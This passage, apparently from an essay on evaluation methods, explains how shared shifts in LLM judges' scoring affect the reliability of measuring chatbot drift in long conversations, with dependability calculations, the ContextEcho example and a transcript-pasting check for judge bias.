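The judges rank the three chatbots identically, and the correlation between their scores is 1. But judge A finds that all three drifted, while judge B finds no drift on average. Judge A may have become harsher over the longer transcripts, or judge B more lenient, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The hypothetical design above can take account of this. If the judges' shared shifts have a variance of 0.06, and the conversations and probes cause no such shifts, the study with ten conversations, ten probes and three judges has a dependability coefficient of

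0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0214 + 0.06/3) ≈ 0.49

compared with 0.65 for the ranking. With twenty, twenty and five, it is 0.63 instead of 0.78. Testing more chatbots doesn't help, because the judges' shifts affect all of them. With three judges, these shifts alone give the average change across all the chatbots a standard error of √(0.06/3), or 0.14 points. A real average fall of 0.2 points would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero, and the developer would need at least six judges to make it clear.

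Judges can disagree about drift because there are too few answers to score, as well as because their standards differ. *ContextEcho* used two judges to check drift in 19 models. They agreed on its direction for only 13, but both found the same average drift, and the one outright reversal disappeared when the researchers collected more answers. Much of the disagreement was probably noise, since each model gave only five answers after each of the conversation histories being compared.

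Adding judges also can't correct a shift that all of them share. If every LLM judge gets harsher as transcripts get longer, twenty of them will agree on drift that isn't there. Luz de Araujo and colleagues showed judges only the probe and the answer, which removes the transcript that could cause this shift. If the judges need the transcript, researchers can measure the shift by pasting a chatbot's round 1 answer into the round 60 transcript and having the judges score it again. A lower score for the same answer would have to come from the judges' response to the longer transcript.
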